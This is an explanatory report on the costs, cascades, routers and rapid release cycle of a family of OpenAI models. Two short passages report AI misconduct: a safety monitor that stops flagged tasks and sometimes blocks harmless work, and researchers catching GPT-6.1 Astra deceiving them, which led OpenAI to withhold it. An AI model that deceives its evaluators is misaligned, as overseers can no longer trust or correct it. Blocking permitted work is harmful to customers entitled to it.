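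In 100 jobs, Luna makes 20 mistakes. The check catches 16 of them and misses four. Sol fails on half the jobs that Luna fails on, so if Sol redoes the 16, it gets eight wrong. The customer ends up with 12 wrong answers, two more than if Sol had done all 100 jobs.

| Arrangement | Token cost per job | Wrong answers | Cheapest overall when an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna alone | $0.003 | 20% | Less than $0.12 |
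| Luna, then Sol | $0.013 | 12% | $0.12 to $0.80 |
| Luna, then Astra | $0.051 | 7.2% | $0.80 to $1.65 |
| Sol, then Astra | $0.084 | 5.2% | $1.65 to $18 |
| Astra alone | $0.300 | 4% | More than $18 |
| Sol alone | $0.060 | 10% | Never |

Sol alone is never the best choice here, because going from Luna straight to Astra costs less and leaves fewer errors. This depends on having a good free check. If the check catches half the errors instead of 80%, Astra alone becomes cheapest when an error costs $7.50. Without a check, the customer has to pick one model for all jobs. Luna is cheapest if an error costs less than 57 cents, Sol if it costs between 57 cents and $4, and Astra if it costs more than $4.

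Astra alone is also cheaper than all three cascades if each check costs more than about 29 cents, whatever an error costs. A reviewer paid $60 an hour earns 29 cents in about 17 seconds.

GPT-6 Sol cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra at launch. According to Zapier, GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. With the same success rates and no check, the new ratio would lower the point at which Astra beats Sol from $4 to $3.

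### What this calculation leaves out

The example gives each model the same number of tokens, but stronger models often need fewer. Artificial Analysis counted 42 million output tokens for Astra at max effort on its September index, compared with a median of 62 million. CloudZero reported an OpenAI estimate that Astra's best configuration cost about 57% less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the coding test DeepSWE. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much, which implies it used about a sixth as many, if the mix of token types was similar. GPT-6 Sol's prices are half those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but if it used as many tokens, Astra would still be slightly cheaper on that test.

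CloudZero expects such savings only on long, failure-prone tasks with many steps. A question that Sol answers on the first attempt costs more on Astra.

Trying Luna first can also add delay, because when its answer fails, the user waits for Luna, the check and then Sol. A cheaper model isn't always faster. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra finished computer tasks in about half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took. Price and accuracy are a poor guide to speed in general. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with similar accuracy and cost on a test of tool use and estimated response times of 262 seconds for one and 32 for the other.

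Switching models in the middle of a session loses the cache. In the 30-step session priced earlier, the history reaches 50,000 tokens by step 16. Switching from Sol to Astra at that point costs 62.5 cents to load the history, as much as the whole session costs on Sol. Switching from Astra to Sol at the same step costs about 3 cents more than staying on Astra for that step, but saves about 8 cents on the next one. Delegation avoids the problem because the main model keeps its history and cache, and the cheaper model starts with a short prompt.

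An early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from an error, it completes 30 steps correctly 55% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. A gap of 1.5 points per step can become a gap of 31 points over the whole task. Agents correct some of their mistakes, so the real gap is probably smaller, but a test on single questions may still overstate how well a cheap model will do in a long session.

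A cascade also depends on failed attempts having no lasting effects. Sol can correct Luna's misreading of an invoice by reading it again, but it can't recall an email that Luna sent to the wrong customer. For agents, it is safer to check each step before the next begins, or to have the cheaper model draft actions for checking before they take effect.

CloudZero reported that Astra's safety monitoring can stop a flagged API task outright and sometimes flags harmless work. A company that passes failed jobs to Astra overnight therefore needs a plan for jobs that Astra doesn't finish.

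### Why Sol at high effort can compete with Astra at low effort

In OpenAI's results, Sol at xhigh effort beat Astra at low effort on the office test AutomationBench. Sol can write far more than Astra for the same money. The job in the example, with 2,000 output tokens, costs $0.30 on Astra. Reading the same input costs $0.04 on Sol, which leaves enough of the $0.30 for 26,000 output tokens, thirteen times as many. Sol can use them to work through the problem, try another approach and check the result.

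Sol's advantage is largest when the input is long, because the customer pays for the input however little the model reasons. If the input were negligible, Sol could write only five times as many tokens as Astra for the same money.

Extra effort helps most with problems where a model can find and correct its own errors. It helps less when the model lacks a fact. It also makes answers slower. A sensible way to choose is to run both models at several effort levels on the same sample of jobs and compare the cost per correct answer.

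OpenAI made a similar case for the previous generation. In its August guide to GPT-5.6, it wrote that the flagship at the highest effort had historically been the best option for long tasks, partly because cheaper models were much worse at handling long contexts and calling tools. It said Luna and Terra could now often perform much like GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for far less money by using more computation per answer.

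### Whether routers beat a fixed rule

Two early systems represent the main approaches in the research. FrugalGPT, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, runs models in a cascade from small to large. RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues, trains a router on people's preferences between answers to decide when to use the larger of two models. Both predate the current generation of reasoning models.

Li and colleagues retested these and other methods under the same conditions. To study cost, they ran 13 leading models, including GPT-5, on 12,446 prompts in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. Because they recorded every model's answer and cost, they could work out how any router would have done. They compared the routers with using GPT-5, the most accurate single model, for everything.

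The best routers raised accuracy by up to 4% or matched GPT-5 for up to 31.7% less money. The 31.7% saving comes from the cheapest setting that turned out to match GPT-5, so a buyer who must choose a setting in advance may save less. FrugalGPT had trouble cutting costs without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models, which its users couldn't change.

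Like *LLMRouterBench*, *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) found routers that did worse than a fixed rule. On five sets of questions, always using the largest model gave an average score of 70.9%, while two existing routers scored 63.7% and 65.4%. The study's own router scored 73.6%, but its whole advantage over the largest model came from one of the five sets.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason by testing 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and comparing them with an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. In the six-arrangement example above, an oracle would match Astra's 96% success rate for 2.7 cents a job instead of 30. The best real routers were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the oracle.

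The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the simplest methods finds the past questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. It came first or second on each of the five benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues concluded that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, rather than which model will succeed on a particular question. Most of the gap to the oracle came from questions that few of the models could answer. On four of the benchmarks, these questions made up at most 16% of the total but accounted for 53% to 68% of the gap. Using ten times as much training data together with larger, better-tuned software for representing the questions improved accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

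An oracle also counts lucky guesses as successes, so some of the gap could be due to chance. Lu and colleagues tested this on one benchmark by running each model ten times and using its majority result, and about 93% of the gap remained.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) describes the same pattern, with the best routers scoring a few points above the best single model and the oracle roughly twenty points above those routers.

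These results favour a fixed rule that assigns work by type, like the one in OpenAI's guide. When Li and colleagues compared small models, the leading routers did about as well as a rule that assigned each dataset to the model with the best score on it. A company that knows whether a document is an invoice or a legal dispute already has much of the information a good router would extract.

The research may understate the savings available among the GPT-6 models. The studies measure how well a router uses the different strengths of models from many makers, while Luna, Sol and Astra differ mainly in overall ability and price. If a company sends 90% of its jobs to Sol and 10% to Astra, in line with CloudZero's advice to reserve top models for a small share of the work, the average job in the example costs 8.4 cents, or 72% less than on Astra. The company can save this much without a sophisticated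 router, as long as Sol does 90% of the jobs well enough.

Lu and colleagues suggest that better routers may need part of a model's answer before choosing which model to use. A cascade already uses a complete answer, and it should work better than a router wherever software can check the result with little computation.

### How companies use the models

Companies have said more about which model they use than about how they divide work among several. OpenAI's October guide lists Harvey, Cognition, Hex and Invideo as building with Astra. Invideo, which makes video software, reported about three times the success rate on colour grading and correction. A result like that can justify Astra's price, because a failed edit wastes a person's time as well as tokens.

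The software company Hypha reported that GPT-5.6 Luna kept 98% of GPT-5.5's accuracy in extracting information from documents at one-eighteenth of the cost. Serhii Shchoholiev, who leads engineering for Hypha's agents, said the price made document understanding practical in many more of the company's workflows. OpenAI selected these examples for its own guides, so they show what is possible but may not be typical.

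Microsoft's Content Understanding service, which extracts information from documents, speech and video, added the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families in November. Filcik (2026), in *Content Understanding adds GPT-6.1, 6, and 5.6*, tells customers to choose the right model for their workload.

GPT-6.1 Sol can run multi-agent workflows through the API, but OpenAI still labels the feature a beta. Developers can also let a model continue independent work while a slower tool finishes, and send the model corrections while it works. These features make it easier to split a large job into parts, but the developer still has to decide which parts a cheaper model can do.

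## How GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and released GPT-6.1 Sol, a better model at the same price, on September 29 at DevDay, its conference for developers. Companies had a week to test GPT-6 Sol on their own jobs before its replacement came out. Over the next seven weeks, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna, brought back the Terra tier, and released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

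### New models, updates and withdrawals

GPT-6.1 Sol has its own name in the API, `gpt-6.1-sol`, according to AI Watch's *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026). Software that calls `gpt-6-sol` keeps using the old model until a developer changes the name, so a company can test the new model first and go back if it disappoints.

When a provider updates a model without renaming it, existing code starts calling the new version. The same prompt may then produce longer answers or a different format, with no error message. Developers can avoid this only if the provider also offers a fixed version.

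When a provider withdraws a model, requests to it fail. Developers therefore have to switch to another model by the withdrawal date, even if they haven't finished testing the new one.

OpenAI has released a successor to GPT-6 Sol but has not withdrawn the older model. Its September 29 announcement left GPT-6 Sol out of the price comparison, which shows only Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Luna. But eight days later OpenAI published a safety card for an updated GPT-6 Sol, and ChatGPT now uses the model for ordinary questions. Developers can probably still call it too, since Microsoft added the GPT-6 family to its document service in November.

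### What GPT-6.1 Sol improved

OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching Astra in coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. That ratio applies to output and uncached input tokens. Cached input costs $0.10 per million tokens, half of GPT-6 Sol's rate and a tenth of Astra's, so an agent that uses caching well saves more. The 30-step session priced earlier costs $0.48 on GPT-6.1 Sol, less than a sixth of the $3.12 it costs on Astra.

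Artificial Analysis confirmed most of the claim. The table shows its late-September results at max effort. The scores for GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra were calculated from the gaps it reported.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's largest gain over GPT-6 Sol was 12 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. That would raise its score to about 56%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but the test is so small that the lead could be due to chance. On AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's work had better content and analysis but slightly worse presentation.

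On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh effort scored one point above Astra at less than 15% of Astra's cost per task. At max effort, it scored two points below Astra.

In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6 Sol had scored lower than its predecessor on the coding test DeepSWE, and GPT-6.1 Sol also made up that difference. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's score.

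GPT-6.1 Sol was also more factually accurate. According to Schenck, 7.7% of its answers at lower effort contained a factual error, about a third less than GPT-6 Sol's 11.4%. OpenAI had claimed in September that GPT-6 Sol made half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI used the same test and settings both times, GPT-5.6 Sol made a mistake in roughly 23% of its answers.

On Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, GPT-6.1 Sol's share of correct answers was 8 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol's. If GPT-6 Sol had answered half the questions correctly, this gain and the lower hallucination rate would have cut the share of questions answered wrongly from 30% to about 23%.

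### Why the replacement came so soon

Neither Schenck nor Artificial Analysis reports an explanation from OpenAI for the one-week interval. On September 28, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns about its safety. Schenck wrote that researchers had caught Astra deceiving them, while GPT-6.1 Sol raised no red flags in its safety tests. The dates suggest that OpenAI had prepared a whole 6.1 generation for its conference but was willing to release only Sol.

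Training a model and testing its safety take longer than a week, so OpenAI was almost certainly far along with GPT-6.1 Sol when it launched GPT-6 Sol. The earlier launch gave customers the halved price a week sooner, but many developers who spent that week moving from GPT-5.6 Sol would have waited if they had known another model was coming.

The release also made OpenAI's model names, which Wheatley already found confusing, harder to follow. Because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its highest-numbered model was no longer its most capable.

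### The October update and ordinary chat

OpenAI's October 7 safety card covers new versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna under their old names. GPT-6 Sol already had a successor, but OpenAI probably updated it because ChatGPT's ordinary Chat mode now relies mostly on it. GPT-6.1 Sol was not available in Chat at launch. OpenAI had also made a separate Chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

OpenAI repeated many safety tests on the updated models, covering health advice, factual errors in conversations that users had flagged, and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). OpenAI evidently thought the models' behavior might have changed. The tests provide little evidence about whether either model got better or worse at coding and office work.

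If the update was for Chat, the name "GPT-6 Sol" covers at least two models, the September one that developers first tested and the October one that ChatGPT users talk to. Someone who refines a prompt in Chat and then builds it into software could get different answers from the software.

### GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2

GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26, the date of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It costs half as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reported that Terra at medium effort matched Astra on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work, at a tenth of the price per token. It also scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra for about a third of the cost.

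OpenAI said Terra at max effort cost about a ninth as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5. Terra's input, cached input and output tokens each cost a quarter as much as Opus 5.5's, so Terra must also have used less than half as many tokens.

Terra is half the price of GPT-6.1 Sol per token, but it was only 24% cheaper per task in Artificial Analysis' October index, which used harder tests than the September one. With both models at max effort, Terra cost $0.96 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27, which means Terra used about 50% more tokens.

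OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as "for your hardest projects" and Sol as for everyday work. Astra's input and output prices fell by 20% and its cached input price by 60%, while Sol's prices stayed the same, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

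The table applies each model's launch prices to the 30-step session, assuming the same number of tokens and the same cache-write premium for every model.

| Model | Release | Input / cached input / output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | $10 / $1.00 / $50 | $3.12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 22 | $2 / $0.20 / $10 | $0.62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $0.03 |
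| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 29 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $0.48 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | October 26 | $1 / $0.05 / $5 | $0.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | $8 / $0.40 / $40 | $1.94 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 17 | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $0.48 |

GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, two points more than GPT-6.1 Sol and the same as GPT-6 Astra. It costs about 15% as much per task as Astra, or about 94 cents based on Astra's $6.24 on the October index. That is a quarter less than GPT-6.1 Sol at the same token prices, which supports OpenAI's statement that the new models need fewer output tokens.

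The cost of matching GPT-6 Astra's score therefore fell by about 85% in the 75 days after Astra's launch. Gundlach and colleagues had found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten in a year. The comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's progress because it starts from Astra's most expensive effort setting, where the last few points cost the most.

### When a higher score hides a loss

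GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol on the Coding Agent Index, mostly because of a 14-point drop on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA. Artificial Analysis found that the new model was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. This may be partly because it writes fewer tokens, though a model can also save tokens by reasoning less. But OpenAI reported that on another coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

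*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers of GPT-6.2 also found that the models got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI acknowledged that there was still room to improve the experience, but believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Even professional reviewers may therefore have judged a version that customers never used.

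### Luna and the GPT-5.6 models

Luna appears to have no successor. The GPT-6.2 launch covered only Astra and Sol, and OpenAI's list of safety cards has no entry for GPT-6.1 Luna. The list shows another update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, so Luna has changed twice under the same name.

GPT-5.6 Sol has probably gone back to $5 for input and $30 for output, since its promotional rate was due to end on November 30. At those prices, the 30-step session would cost $1.63, more than three times as much as on GPT-6.2 Sol.

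OpenAI last announced prices for the other two in July: $2 for input and $12 for output for Terra, and $0.20 and $1.20 for Luna. It was apparently still selling GPT-5.6 Terra in late October, when it described GPT-6.1 Terra as 50% cheaper. GPT-6.1 Terra's input price is 50% below the July price, but its output price is 58% below.

### How long the September claims lasted

The claim that GPT-6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 at 9% of the cost became outdated fastest, because Opus 5.5 was already out. A week later, OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Opus 5.5 on the same office test, AutomationBench. Wheatley reported that GPT-6.1 Sol also won, but at around a third of Opus 5.5's cost.

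GPT-6 Sol was on the cost frontier for seven days. Artificial Analysis then found that no other model matched GPT-6.1 Sol's score at a lower cost, at any of GPT-6.1 Sol's effort levels. After that, developers starting new projects had little reason to choose GPT-6 Sol.

Both later versions of Sol kept GPT-6 Sol's input and output prices. Luna is still in the range at the same price, but it has been updated twice since the September benchmark results.

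### What frequent replacement costs users

Switching to a better model at the same price still costs money, because a company has to check that the model works on its own jobs. Suppose a company runs the 30-step session on GPT-6 Sol and considers moving to GPT-6.1 Sol, which would save 14 cents per session. Testing the new model on 300 past jobs costs about $145 in tokens. Paying a person $60 an hour to spend five minutes checking each result adds $1,500.

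The company needs about 11,800 sessions to earn back that $1,645. GPT-6.2 Sol arrived 49 days after GPT-6.1 Sol, so the company would have to run about 240 sessions a day to recover the money before the next decision. A smaller customer should switch only if the new model also does better work. If correcting a failed job costs $5 and the new model fails 4 percentage points less often, the company saves another 20 cents per session and recovers the cost of the test after about 4,800 sessions.

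Three hundred jobs are also too few to reliably detect a small decline. If a model succeeds on 80% of them, the standard error of its score is about 2.3 percentage points, so the test could miss a three-point loss. It would easily detect a loss as large as GPT-6.2 Sol's 14 points on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, provided the company's jobs resembled that benchmark.

Switching models within GPT-6 is otherwise fairly easy. TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* notes that developers can move between the models with the same APIs, and that OpenAI publishes a guide to prompting and migration. Checking the results is the main expense. If software can check them, the company in the example pays only the $145 for tokens and recovers it after about 1,000 sessions.
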